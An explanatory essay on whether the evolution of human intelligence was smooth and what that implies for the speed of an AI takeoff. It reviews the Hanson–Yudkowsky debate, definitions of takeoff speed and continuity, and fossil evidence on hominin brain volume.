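# Was the evolution of human intelligence smooth, and what does it imply for the speed of AI takeoff?

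## What is being compared when human evolution is used to forecast AI?

People who forecast AI often argue from the evolution of human intelligence, because it is the only known case in which a general problem-solver arose from something less capable. They look at how the abilities of human ancestors grew over a few million years, infer how hard minds are to improve, and apply the result to machines. If our ancestors' minds did not get harder to improve as they became more capable, AI might pass the human level quickly. The inference may fail, though, if human ancestors improved for reasons peculiar to their history.

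The argument starts from the puzzle that a modest biological difference between humans and chimpanzees accompanies an enormous practical one. The lines leading to the two species separated some six to seven million years ago, about a tenth of the time since the last dinosaurs. Their brains still share the same gross anatomy, though the human brain is about three times as large. Yet chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and fish for termites with stripped twigs, while humans build spacecraft. This practical gap opened somewhere along the human lineage, meaning the ancestors and close relatives of living people since the split.

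### Selection and engineering as search

Natural selection works on populations whose members differ in ways that their offspring partly inherit. Variants that leave more offspring become more common. New variants come from mutation and from the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, and neither process favours useful changes over harmful ones. Over many generations this amounts to a search in which small changes that help in present conditions spread, and later changes build on them. A change that would help only after five further changes has no advantage when it first appears, so it can spread only by luck.

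Optimisation is any process that finds rare good designs, among a vast number of possible ones, far more often than random trial would. What counts as good depends on the process. Natural selection has no purpose, but its criterion is reproductive success in the current environment. Engineers judge designs by what they are trying to build. They can also do things that selection cannot, such as accepting a worse prototype on the way to a better product, or borrowing a part from an unrelated machine. In AI, the engineering includes a further search called training, in which an algorithm makes a long series of small adjustments to the numbers in a neural network to reduce its errors.

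Two quantities matter for any such search. Optimisation pressure is how much search effort goes into a trait per unit of time, which in evolution means the strength of selection on that trait. Optimisation efficiency is how much improvement a given amount of pressure and resources buys. Animal breeders have a simple equation that keeps the two apart:

R = h² × S

S is the gap between the average of the individuals that reproduce and the average of the whole population, h² is the share of the variation in the trait that offspring reliably inherit, and R is the change in the average by the next generation. If the parents average 10 points above the population on some trait and h² is 0.4, the next generation averages 4 points higher than the last. Selection twice as strong, with half the heritability, would also give 4 points, so the size of the change alone doesn't show how strong selection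 was.

### Speed and continuity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and its speed is measured in calendar time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff "fast" if it takes minutes, hours or days, "moderate" if it takes months or years, and "slow" if it takes decades or centuries, as listed in Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*. The start and the end are both vague, since a system can be far better than people at one task and worse at another, so some forecasters use narrower milestones. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for example, predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

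Continuity is a separate matter. Progress is continuous when a stated measure stays on its earlier trend, and discontinuous when it jumps well above that trend. The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI-safety centre, describes continuity as a measure of "surprise". AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) is more exact, counting how many years of progress at the earlier rate a single advance contains. By that count, computer chess gained a bit over five years at once in 2007. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls jumps of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and anything above that "large".

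An invented example shows how much the two can differ. If a score of 100 represents human level and 6,400 represents a level far beyond it, takeoff requires six doublings.

| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier trend | doubles every 2 months | doubles every 5 years |
| Largest single jump | none | eightfold, at the start of takeoff |
| Size of that jump in years of earlier progress | 0 | 15 |
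| Time from 100 to 6,400 | 1 year | 15 years |

History A is fast and perfectly continuous, so anyone who had plotted the score could have predicted the whole takeoff. History B contains a moderate discontinuity but still lasts fifteen years, because three more doublings remain at the old pace after the jump.

Real technologies can look like History A. Barnett's earlier post *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) describes generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator. In 2014 they produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 nearly photorealistic ones, yet no single project got far ahead of the others. Barnett adds that continuous progress can still create a large gap in power. Rifles, for example, improved a little each decade, and nations that could manufacture them had a great advantage over those that couldn't.

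The debate's terms have blurred this distinction for years. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. By this definition, world output could quadruple in five years and the takeoff could still count as "slow", even though output now takes about 25 years to double, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* suggests that a smooth takeoff might, on average, take less calendar time than a sharp one, because AI would contribute to AI development throughout instead of only near the end.

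The word "discontinuous" also causes confusion. In mathematics it means a gap in the curve, which hardly anyone in this debate expects. Many people who use the word, or whose views others describe with it, mean only that the curve will be very steep. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that people who applied the label to his position had usually misread it. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* reproduces remarks in which he expected different teams to build AI in different ways and some of the resulting curves to be "very, very steep early on", like the rise in the quality of Google's search engine when it went from not working to working a little. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that she usually means one system doing much better than the one before it. In her view, a leap during the training of a single system matters only if the finished system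 is far ahead of its predecessor. Applied to humans, her question is about successive populations and species rather than how fast a child learns.

Whether a change counts as continuous also depends on which trend one extends. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* points out that technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a forecaster in 1800 who failed to foresee the industrial revolution would have extrapolated badly. Someone who saw history as a series of growth modes, each faster than the last, might have been less surprised.

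### Four things that could be smooth or abrupt

All of this applies to the human lineage. We can't say whether its evolution was smooth without specifying which quantity we mean, and there are at least four candidates.

Of the four things that could be compared, brain size is the easiest to track, because researchers can measure the space inside fossil skulls. Individual cognitive ability, meaning what one ape or one person can work out, remember or learn, leaves no fossils, so researchers infer it from living species and from the things that ancestors made. Tools and other artefacts survive, at least when made of stone, but they reflect what a group has passed down as well as what any member could invent. The fourth is power over the environment, meaning how far a population can turn its surroundings to its own use, which shows in its size, range and energy use. Spacecraft are mostly examples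 of artefacts and power over the environment.

AI Impacts makes a similar distinction between intelligence and its returns in setting out the argument from human evolution. Humans are vastly more successful than their relatives in certain ways, which suggests a discontinuity "in returns, if not in intelligence itself". The group also doubts that superior individual minds explain this success, since language and other innovations may have made human groups far more intelligent without increasing individual intelligence as much.

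The same history can be smooth in the first of these quantities and abrupt in the last. In a hypothetical lineage, brain size rises in equal steps, and each step lets learners master slightly more of what their elders know. Every generation adds one new skill to the group's stock and loses the old skills its learners fail to master. If learners master a share p of the old skills, the stock eventually settles at 1/(1 − p) skills, where losses equal additions. Farming, in this example, requires 40 skills at once.

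| Brain size (index) | Share of old skills that learners master | Skills the group holds | Can it farm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 | no |
| 110 | 92% | 12.5 | no |
| 120 | 94% | about 17 | no |
| 130 | 96% | 25 | no |
| 140 | 98% | 50 | yes |

The numbers are made up, and real ancestors may not have followed a similar pattern. In the example, brain size and individual learning increase in equal steps throughout, while the stock of skills grows slowly at first and then doubles in the last step. If power over the environment comes from farming, it stays nearly flat for four rows and then jumps. Whether the last step looks sudden therefore depends on which of these is measured. The jump is a threshold effect, a large change in what a system can achieve after a small change in the system, and it doesn't require evolution to have produced a new kind of brain.

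Part of the contrast comes from the choice of scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard measure of chess strength. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength in terms of the odds of winning, and the programs have improved exponentially on that measure. Another of Ord's examples uses the same arithmetic as the table above. As a system's reliability approaches 100%, its mean time between failures approaches infinity, although nothing dramatic has happened to the system. Choosing a scale is harder still for intelligence. Ord notes that there is no agreed conception of what to measure, and that even a complete ranking of minds by intelligence would not determine how to put numbers on them. A claim that ancestral intelligence rose "steadily" therefore assumes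 a scale, even if the scale is unstated.

### From the trajectory to a forecast

The inference from human evolution to AI has three steps, and each needs a premise that the fossils alone do not supply.

The argument begins with the claim that the cognitive ability of human ancestors, on some reasonable scale, rose at a steady or increasing pace up to the modern human level. Most of the evidence comes from skulls, artefacts and the present dominance of our species, so the first premise is that these are a fair guide to ability.

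The next step is to infer from the trajectory how hard intelligence was to improve. The pace of improvement is the product of pressure and efficiency. If the pace held up and the pressure on intelligence stayed roughly constant, then efficiency cannot have fallen, and each further gain in intelligence was about as easy for selection to find as the one before. Eliezer Yudkowsky relied on a premise of this kind in his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. The premise has to exclude another possibility under the breeders' equation, that the same 4 points per generation came from ever stronger selection on a trait that was getting ever harder to improve. The pace could also have held up because evolution became better at searching, for instance if the lineage began to produce more useful heritable variation. The ease of the later gains would then be due partly to better search and only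 partly to the nature of intelligence.

The final step applies the result to AI by assuming that engineers looking for better AI designs face about as much difficulty as selection did in altering primate brains, or at least not much more. If so, AI progress should not stall near the human level, and with research effort constant or growing, AI would pass through that level quickly. Many versions of the argument add recursive self-improvement, in which an AI's gains in ability speed up the work that produces further gains.

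If all three steps hold, they lead to a conclusion about the speed of takeoff, but not about whether it is discontinuous. A short takeoff is discontinuous only if AI's earlier progress, on the measure in question, gave forecasters no reason to expect the steep part of the curve.

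## How does steady selection become an argument for a fast AI takeoff?

The best-known argument from human evolution to a fast takeoff began as an answer to an objection. In 2008, Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Hanson debated AI takeoff in a long series of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to redesign itself could go from modest ability to overwhelming power very quickly. People often objected that minds might become exponentially harder to improve, so that each equal gain would take, say, ten times as much work as the one before. A self-improving AI would then stall, however much of its ability it put into improving itself.

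Yudkowsky replied that our ancestors had not stalled. He said the selection pressure on them had been roughly constant, and later improvements did not seem to have taken exponentially longer than earlier ones.

### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky never set the argument out formally. Pieced together from several posts, it follows the three steps already described and adds feedback at the end:

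1. Natural selection put a roughly constant pressure on the human lineage, and the workings of selection hardly changed.
2. Under that pressure, brains improved at a pace that was, in his words, "linear or accelerating".
3. So returns did not collapse on the way to human level.
4. People who design AI, and AIs that design AI, face a difficulty curve that is no steeper.
5. A smarter ancestor did not make natural selection any better at designing brains, but a smarter AI would be better at designing AI.
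6. An AI good enough to improve its own design would therefore improve faster and faster.

Steady improvement in our ancestors' intelligence is enough for Yudkowsky's argument, even if it was neither fast nor accelerating. From the human record, he infers only that the difficulty of improving intelligence did not climb steeply below the human level. He expects a fast takeoff because of feedback, in which an AI's improvements help it improve itself further. He compared evolution to a labourer who pushes a wheelbarrow at a constant speed, and a self-improving AI to a wheelbarrow whose speed grows with the distance it has covered.

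He called a level without this feedback "protected". A cat is enormously complicated, but the process that produced it (mutate, recombine, reproduce, select) is simple and stayed much the same as cats evolved. Similarly, each human discovery helps people make the next, but they still make them with the same brain the first farmers had. An AI that could rewrite everything about how it thinks would have no such fixed part.

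### What sets the speed of a search

The claim that the workings of selection hardly changed comes from Yudkowsky's *Life's Story Continues* (2008), which breaks the speed of any search into three factors. The first is the search neighbourhood, which is the set of designs reachable from the present one by small changes. It is rich when many of those designs are better than the present one. The second is resources, such as the number of individuals in a population or the computing power available to a program. The third is efficiency, which is how much searching can be done with a given amount of resources. This is narrower than efficiency in the breeders' equation, which also covered how easy the next improvements were to reach.

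An animal that gets more food out of the same land can support a larger population, so more mutations appear in each generation, which raises the resources available to selection. Yudkowsky guessed, without doing the mathematics, that the speed of evolution would grow only with the logarithm of population size, until selection had tried every nearby variant. On that guess, going from a thousand individuals to a million would only double the speed.

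Efficiency changes when the search process changes. His standard example is sex, which added recombination to the cycle of mutation and selection. He argued that such changes are rare because a trait that would speed up evolution for the next thousand generations dies out unless it helps its bearers within the next two or so. He saw almost no such changes between the first sexually reproducing animals and the first humans. If he was right, most of the acceleration in the fossil record over that period must have come from richer neighbourhoods, with each innovation opening the way to others.

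The categories overlap more than this suggests. DNA opened up a vast range of new designs, but it also copied information more faithfully, which changed the search process. Yudkowsky acknowledged the problem, joking that his abstractions were "already breaking down" at that point. A commenter added the example of cone shells, whose venom genes mutate at a very high rate, presumably under genetic control. If one innovation can belong to two categories, the claim that efficiency hardly changed depends partly on how innovations are classified.

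### The cascade

Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) argues that steady selection can produce an apparent leap through a cascade, a run of improvements in which each makes the next easier to reach. He guesses that the human cascade began with an ability chimpanzees share, modelling what others will do. In our ancestors this led to better models of themselves, which supported recursive thought (thoughts nested inside other thoughts), which made language possible. Language led to politics, which rewarded outwitting rivals, and finally people began to choose witty mates. On this account, the cascade never began in the chimpanzee line.

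Yudkowsky's second example, from recorded history, was farming. Settled farmers traded repeatedly, which led to records of debt and then to writing. Surplus food also allowed some people to specialise, and he thought that one person who spends a lifetime on a subject adds more to it than a hundred farmers who think about it now and then. He considered the hundredfold growth in population less important than what it led to.

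Yudkowsky uses human evolution as an example of steady selection pressure on ever easier steps, but in his own account, politics *increased* the pressure for outwitting others. Although he didn't insist on the details (his list ends with "or something"), it is hard to think of a similar plausible story in which language and social life leave the pressure on brains unchanged.

### Four histories behind one curve

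A worked example shows why this matters. It is a simplification that treats speed as the plain product of the three factors, which real populations would not obey. A "try" is a birth whose success depends on the quality of the brain, so stronger selection on brains counts as more tries. Efficiency is the share of tries that do useful searching, and the neighbourhood is the average gain from a useful try, in points of ability. In the first million years:

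speed = neighbourhood × resources × efficiency = 0.1 × 1,000 × 1% = 1 point per million years

Ability starts at 1 point, and the table follows four invented lineages through four periods of a million years each.

| Lineage | Neighbourhood (points per useful try) | Resources (tries) | Efficiency | Gain in each period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: richer neighbourhood | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 | 1,000 | 1% | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
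| B: better search | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| C: stronger selection | 0.1 | 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 | 1% | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| D: poorer neighbourhood, much better search | 0.1, 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 | 1,000 | 1%, 4%, 16%, 64% | 1, 2, 4, 8 |

All four lineages double their ability every million years and end at 16 points. Someone with a perfect record of ability over time would see the same accelerating curve in each case, so they could not tell which factor had produced it.

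The lineages lead to very different forecasts for AI. Suppose engineers take over at 16 points with their own search, which makes 10 useful tries per period, as many as selection made at the start. If the neighbourhood stays on its trend, they gain 16 points in the next period in lineage A, 1 point in lineages B and C, and about 0.06 points in lineage D.

Yudkowsky's argument holds in A, B and C, because feedback can build on constant returns. It fails in D, where the yield of each useful try had fallen to an eighth of its earlier level and a better search process hid the decline. Rising selection pressure could also have hidden it, so the first premise has to rule out both rising pressure and improving search.

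### How much weight Yudkowsky put on the human case

Yudkowsky was more careful about the evidence than some summaries of his position suggest. He wrote that the difference between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence. He said "lightly" because a few million years is long enough for a good deal of complex adaptation, so the difference could be the sum of a cascade of adaptations. As evidence for a threshold, he pointed to the shared anatomy of the two brains and to artefacts, which seemed to become much more sophisticated rather suddenly a few tens of thousands of years ago.

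He also saw that a threshold in evolution cannot work like a machine that does nothing until its last gear is added, because each earlier change had to be useful before the last one arrived. If a last set of changes did make the difference, he thought the most likely candidate was reflection, a brain's ability to model or control itself. Another candidate was motivation, since more curious individuals might have put the brainpower they already had to different uses. If curiosity made the difference, he would not expect AI to go through the same leap, although AI might then be more effective at early stages than human evolution would suggest.

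Yudkowsky called the step from evolution to AI analogical and "at best good for qualitative predictions". He noted that the cascade is a sample of one, from a search process very unlike human thought. *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is his imagined dialogue between a believer and a sceptic about what the first humans might achieve. In the comments, a reader asked how this was not a surface analogy. Yudkowsky answered, "It is," and added that if it proved anything, the debate would already be over.

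### Hanson's reply

Hanson agreed that a large acceleration might be coming. He tracked history by what he called realised capability, meaning population and resource use, and left open which inventions lay behind it. On that measure, history is a series of exponential growth modes, each with a fairly steady percentage growth rate and a much shorter doubling time than the last. The three most recent transitions were the arrival of humans, then farming, then industry, and he judged that they had raised the growth rate by similar amounts. If the next one resembles them, the world economy would then double in somewhere between a month and a year. This could still mean a fast takeoff in calendar time, but the whole economy would share in it. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought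 Yudkowsky's figure was over 10%.

In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008), Hanson then tried to test Yudkowsky's account against the past. He read it as a ranking, in which natural selection itself and human culture should have brought the largest jumps in growth. Cells, sex, writing and science should have brought the next largest, and everything else much smaller ones. The main events in the fossil record are the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), thread-like bacteria (3.5), single cells with nuclei (1.8), sexually reproducing ones (1.1) and animals (0.6). Hanson counted perhaps two of the five as changes to the search process, both from the second rank. He granted that fossils are a poor guide here, but thought that farming and industry gave a clearer test. Few early farmers could write, and what they wrote did not help much with farming. He thought it more likely that knowledge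 of plants and animals had built up until people could live in one place. Scientific thinking had also appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He attributed that revolution to networks of specialists that only a large, dense economy could support. If changes to the search process mattered less in the past than the ranking implies, an AI's ability to rewrite itself might matter less too, and an AI could have that ability without the wisdom to make useful changes.

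Yudkowsky objected that he had never meant to derive such predictions, and that population was the wrong thing to measure. A new kind of wolf might be 20% better at hunting but burn 10% more energy. Where prey is limited, these wolves would replace the old ones and the total number would fall, even though selection had improved the design. He preferred to measure how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. That is a fair answer to Hanson's test, but fossils seldom show how long a replacement took, so history can do little to confirm Yudkowsky's theory either. Hanson had already asked why, if past changes to the search process don't line up with past accelerations, we should expect the next one to cause an acceleration.

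Hanson and Yudkowsky came close to agreeing that an innovation's effect doesn't depend only on whether it changes the search process. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post *Life's Story Continues*, Hanson wrote that the "oomph" of an innovation depends on "a lot more than whether it is 'meta'", for instance on how much new search space it opens. He added that meta innovations may have larger effects on average, but that one innovation can make others easier in many ways. Yudkowsky had already said in the post that an innovation that leaves the search process alone need not have small effects.

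The remaining dispute was about method. Every forecast uses abstractions, which keep some details and ignore others. Hanson gave the example of a hammer, which we can describe by its length and head mass to predict how hard it hits, or by its colour and texture to judge whether it would look good on a wall. Neither description is deeper than the other, and we can only find out which is useful for a given purpose by trying them on cases. Hanson preferred the abstractions of economic growth theory because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. Yudkowsky had worked out his own, which few others had applied to anything. Hanson's *Vet Abstractions* describes this reliance on little-tested abstractions as his main criticism of discussions of AI risk in general.

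Hanson also cited the example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who led a team in the 1960s whose plan was to build tools that would help it build better tools. The team demonstrated video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, lost most of its funding a few years later, and broke up without having become radically productive.

Yudkowsky thought it bizarre to compare a mouse with a mind that can improve itself. He also argued that putting brains, farming, industry and AI into one category comes close to assuming the conclusion. Nothing resembled evolution before the first molecule that copied itself, so nobody could have predicted evolution from a trend, though someone who understood the chemistry might have. I think Yudkowsky and Hanson each had a point about the other's evidence. Economists tested their theories on economies, and applying them to primate brains is a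 big leap. Three transitions are also a very small sample, though a better one than a single cascade.

Hanson also noted, in a comment on *Surprised by Brains*, that species boundaries block the transfer of useful genes. Once our ancestors had evolved a better brain, it could spread only through their descendants, and chimpanzees had no way to copy it. Human inventions, by contrast, spread to other groups through imitation and talk. The gap between humans and chimpanzees may therefore partly reflect this barrier, which would make the gap a poor guide to how far one AI project could get ahead of others. Yudkowsky replied that people couldn't copy an AI's improved mental machinery either, though this doesn't show that other AIs couldn't.

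### The 2013 version

Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the problem as a question about investment, namely how large the returns are when a mind uses its thinking, or the computing power its thinking earns, to produce a better mind. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron produced on average k further neutrons. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. If k is just above 1, the reaction grows steadily (at k = 1.0006, the first reactor doubled its output every two minutes), and if k is well above 1, it explodes. Similarly, a mind's self-improvement would fizzle out if its gains led to ever smaller further gains. Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson the expectation that AI would behave like the world economy, which in this comparison has a k slightly above 1. He himself expected k to be well above 1 for AI.

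The human lineage was his first piece of evidence against the fizzle. It took roughly 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, a small-brained ape that walked upright, to the larger-brained *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. If each step in ability had required ten times as much evolution as the last, the second interval should have been far longer than the first. Brains also did not have to become a hundred times larger, and he credited most of the difference in ability to better organisation.

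He acknowledged that the three names are arbitrary markers and that nobody has measured the differences in ability between them. His first answer was admittedly an impression, that throat shapes, tools and campfires "just sort of look linear", or somewhat better than linear. His second was that steeply diminishing returns should have produced close competitors. Chimpanzees would have had time to reach a simple protolanguage while our ancestors struggled from there to full grammar. By comparison, many species are poisonous, and none is far ahead of the rest. The absence of living rivals is suggestive, but it also fits a history in which our ancestors displaced them.

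In the report, Yudkowsky also dropped the premise of constant pressure. He now thought that selection on brains had almost certainly intensified, because the more our ancestors did with their brains, the more their competition depended on intelligence. Intelligence could then have grown at an accelerating rate even if returns were only linear. He used population genetics to argue that returns could not have been much worse than linear. A mutation that raises its bearer's reproductive success by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations among N individuals. For an advantage of 3% among 500,000 individuals, this gives a 6% chance and 875 generations, or some 22,000 years at 25 years each. With an advantage of 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to nearly 220,000 years. If improvements to the brain had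 come to offer such small advantages, evolution would have slowed drastically, however strong the general pressure.

This is the report's best argument about human evolution, but it limits only how much *reproductive* returns could have declined, and AI takeoff depends on cognitive returns. Yudkowsky admitted this gap. If everyone wants the cleverest available mate, being slightly cleverer can greatly increase reproductive success, but a machine working on a scientific problem gets no such bonus. The same would hold wherever success depends on being slightly better than a rival. He thought it would take a "baroque interpretation" of the evolutionary record to infer diminishing returns this way. I am less sure, since rivalry between clever animals is a common explanation of why our brains grew.

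Another worry is that we could only ask these questions on a planet where intelligence did evolve. Yudkowsky, drawing on work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, compared planets to lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes ten hours or a hundred on average. The few who succeed spend about as long on the hardest lock as on the others, so we can't judge a lock's difficulty from how long they took to open it. Similarly, some stage in our past may have been almost impossibly unlikely without having taken especially long. But such stages should be spread out over billions of years. The stretch from *Australopithecus* to us is too short to be a plausible candidate, so Yudkowsky concluded that it was about as hard as it looks.

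To get from evolution to engineering, Yudkowsky argued that improvements within reach of blind selection should usually be easier for designers, who can also reach designs that evolution has produced only a handful of times, such as the freely rotating wheel. If engineers needed eighty years to build an AI on a par with *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another ninety to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*. His reasons were that selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce *Homo erectus* and under two million more to produce *Homo sapiens*, and that humans and chimpanzees share nearly all of their neural architecture. In a footnote he allowed that it could take that long if engineers matched *Homo erectus* on most tasks with a design nothing like its brain, much as chess programs beat people without playing as people do, and that design did not extend to the things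 that only *Homo sapiens* can do.

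## Did ancestral brains and tools change smoothly?

In 2013 Yudkowsky argued that our ancestors improved at a steady pace, citing three species names and what he admitted was an impression. Palaeontologists and archaeologists have better evidence from the volume of fossil braincases and the complexity of stone tools, though neither measures intelligence. Brain volume grew fairly steadily, at least at a coarse scale, while stone tools changed little for most of the period and then became much more elaborate.

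### Three million years of brain volume

The space inside a skull closely matches the size of the brain it held. Researchers used to measure this space by making a cast and seeing how much water it displaced, but now they mostly use CT scans. The methods sometimes give different results. One skull from Java measured 870 cm³ from a cast and 959 cm³ from a scan. The figures below come from Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve's *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023).

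| Species | Approximate dates of the skulls or species | Mean volume (cm³) | Range (cm³) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million years ago | 446 | 387–550 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.0–1.5 million | 609 | 509–687 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.6–1.5 million | 825 | 750–900 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3–0.1 million | 959 | 780–1,225 | 15 |
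| *Homo heidelbergensis* (Africa and Europe) | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 | 1,165–1,325 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000–40,000 | 1,415 | 1,172–1,740 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | a few tens of thousands | 1,499 | 1,285–1,775 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | present | 1,330 | 1,250–1,730 | over 500 |

Several rows are based on only a handful of skulls, and the table isn't a line of descent. Neanderthals and the later *Homo erectus* of Java were relatives of our ancestors with their own evolutionary histories. Some small-brained species also survived until fairly recently, such as *Homo naledi* in southern Africa (about 512 cm³, some 300,000 years ago) and *Homo floresiensis* on Flores, Indonesia (426 cm³, some 100,000 years ago).

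The range for living people is too narrow to describe individuals. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) cites a nineteenth-century sample of 906 people with a mean brain size of 1,244 cm³ and a standard deviation of 124 cm³. Roughly one person in six in that sample would fall below 1,120 cm³.

Between *Australopithecus afarensis* and living people, brain volume rose by about 900 cm³ in roughly three million years, or 0.3 cm³ per thousand years. At about 40 generations per thousand years, the average gain was 0.0075 cm³ per generation. Two people alive at the same time commonly differ by more than 100 cm³.

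This average hides any change of pace, and whether the pace changed depends partly on whether growth is measured in percentages or cubic centimetres. Researchers usually use percentages, because doubling a brain from 400 to 800 cm³ seems a bigger biological change than going from 1,000 to 1,400. Gingerich fitted a single line to 233 skulls on a logarithmic scale, which gives a constant growth rate of about 52% per million years. In cubic centimetres, that growth keeps getting faster.

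| Million years ago | Volume on the fitted line (cm³) | Gain over the previous million years (cm³) | Gain per thousand years (cm³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 405 | | |
| 2 | 614 | 209 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 931 | 317 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 1,412 | 481 | 0.48 |

This growth could reasonably be called steady or accelerating. Either way, it did not slow down as brains approached their modern size, which is what matters for Yudkowsky's argument.

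### Gradual growth or a staircase?

A fitted line smooths over any steps in the data, so researchers also test for steps directly. The usual alternative to gradual growth is punctuated equilibrium, in which a species stays much the same for most of its existence and nearly all change comes in brief bursts, typically when a new species branches off.

*Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* (Du, Zipkin et al., 2018) compared six models of average brain volume, using skulls between 3.2 and 0.5 million years old grouped into periods of 200,000 years. In three of the models, volume drifts up and down at random, tends to grow, or hovers around a fixed level. In the other three, volume stays level at first and then switches once, to a new level, to random drift or to growth. After a penalty for complexity, gradual growth fitted much better than the other models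 and accounted for about two-thirds of the variation. This is good evidence against a single large jump in brain size, but weaker evidence against a series of jumps, because none of the six models allows more than one switch.

Gingerich did find that brain volume grew in steps. He combined data from fourteen earlier studies and left out the heavy-jawed side branch often called *Paranthropus*. In his series, brain volume was roughly level from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, was level again until about 700,000 years ago, and then grew until near the end of the last Ice Age.

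Gingerich's test measures how differences in brain volume increase with the time between skulls. If brains grow steadily, skulls four times as far apart in age should differ four times as much. If volume drifts at random, they should differ about twice as much, and if it only fluctuates around a fixed level, they should differ by the same amount. When Gingerich compared samples of every age with one another, without grouping them, four times the interval gave about one and a half times the difference, which is between drift and no change. This ratio is probably low partly because two skulls of nearly the same age differ mostly through individual variation, which exaggerates the change over short intervals.

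Grouping skulls into longer periods removes much of the noise, but it also changes the verdict.

| Length of the periods | The two "level" phases | The two "growth" phases |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 years | no net change | random drift |
| 100,000 years | no net change | steady growth |
| 200,000 years | random drift | steady growth |

If the whole three million years are treated as one period, only steady growth remains. The turning points stay near 2.0, 1.5 and 0.7 million years ago in most groupings, so they probably aren't just an accident of how the data are grouped. Gingerich prefers periods of 100,000 years because the dates of the skulls are uncertain by about that much.

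### Growth within species or replacement of species

The average brain size of a group of species can rise without brains getting larger in any of them. If one species has a brain of 500 cm³ and another has one of 900 cm³, their average is 700 cm³. When the smaller-brained species dies out, the average rises to 900 cm³. Something like this happened when *Paranthropus* disappeared, and the resulting increase isn't evidence of how hard it was to evolve a larger brain.

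Du and colleagues separated such effects from growth within lineages. They attributed 88% of the overall increase to this growth if the fossils belong to few species, and 64% if they belong to many. The rest came from the arrival of larger-brained species and the loss of smaller-brained ones, mainly between 2.0 and 1.7 million years ago and between 1.4 and 1.1 million years ago.

*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar question using 285 skulls. The team split each skull's date into the average date of its species and how much earlier or later than that average the individual lived. The species' average date should predict brain size if larger-brained species kept replacing smaller-brained ones, while the individual's position within its species should predict it if brains grew within species.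 The models also accounted for body mass and shared ancestry, and the team ran each one on 1,000 versions of the data and 1,000 possible family trees.

Only an individual's position in its species' history had a clear effect on brain size. Later members of a species tended to have larger brains for their body size than earlier ones, and the trend was steeper in more recent species. The number of times a lineage had branched did not predict brain size. Püschel and colleagues concluded that brain size increased gradually but at an accelerating rate, and that punctuated equilibrium does not describe the increase well.

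The analysis has two weaknesses. First, 184 of the skulls have no body mass estimate, so the team assigned them values at random from those recorded for the same species. Second, a line fitted to the brain sizes of a species that lasted several hundred thousand years will slope upwards whether its brains grew steadily or in two bursts.

Tattersall and colleagues read much the same fossils in the opposite way, arguing that most increases in brain size coincide with the arrival of a new species. They see no consistent growth in African skulls between about 2 million and 900,000 years ago, but then a leap with *Homo heidelbergensis* around 600,000 years ago. The disagreement depends partly on where one species ends and the next begins. A group of skulls from Ngandong in Java, some 110,000 years old, averages 1,148 cm³, well above the older skulls from the island. This is evidence of growth within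 *Homo erectus* if the skulls belong to that species, and of a jump if they belong to a separate one. Püschel and colleagues tried several ways of merging and reassigning species and got largely the same result each time, which makes growth within species the better-supported view, though such growth can still be uneven.

### How a burst can disappear

Averaging can completely hide bursts of growth. Suppose that over the last three million years, brain volume grew by 90 cm³ in a 10,000-year burst once every 300,000 years and did not change in between. During a burst it would grow by 9 cm³ per thousand years, thirty times the average rate, and the bursts would take up about 3% of the time. A researcher who averaged all the skulls from each 300,000-year period would see volume rise by 90 cm³ from each period to the next, in a straight line. Du and colleagues used periods of this length when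 they measured growth within lineages.

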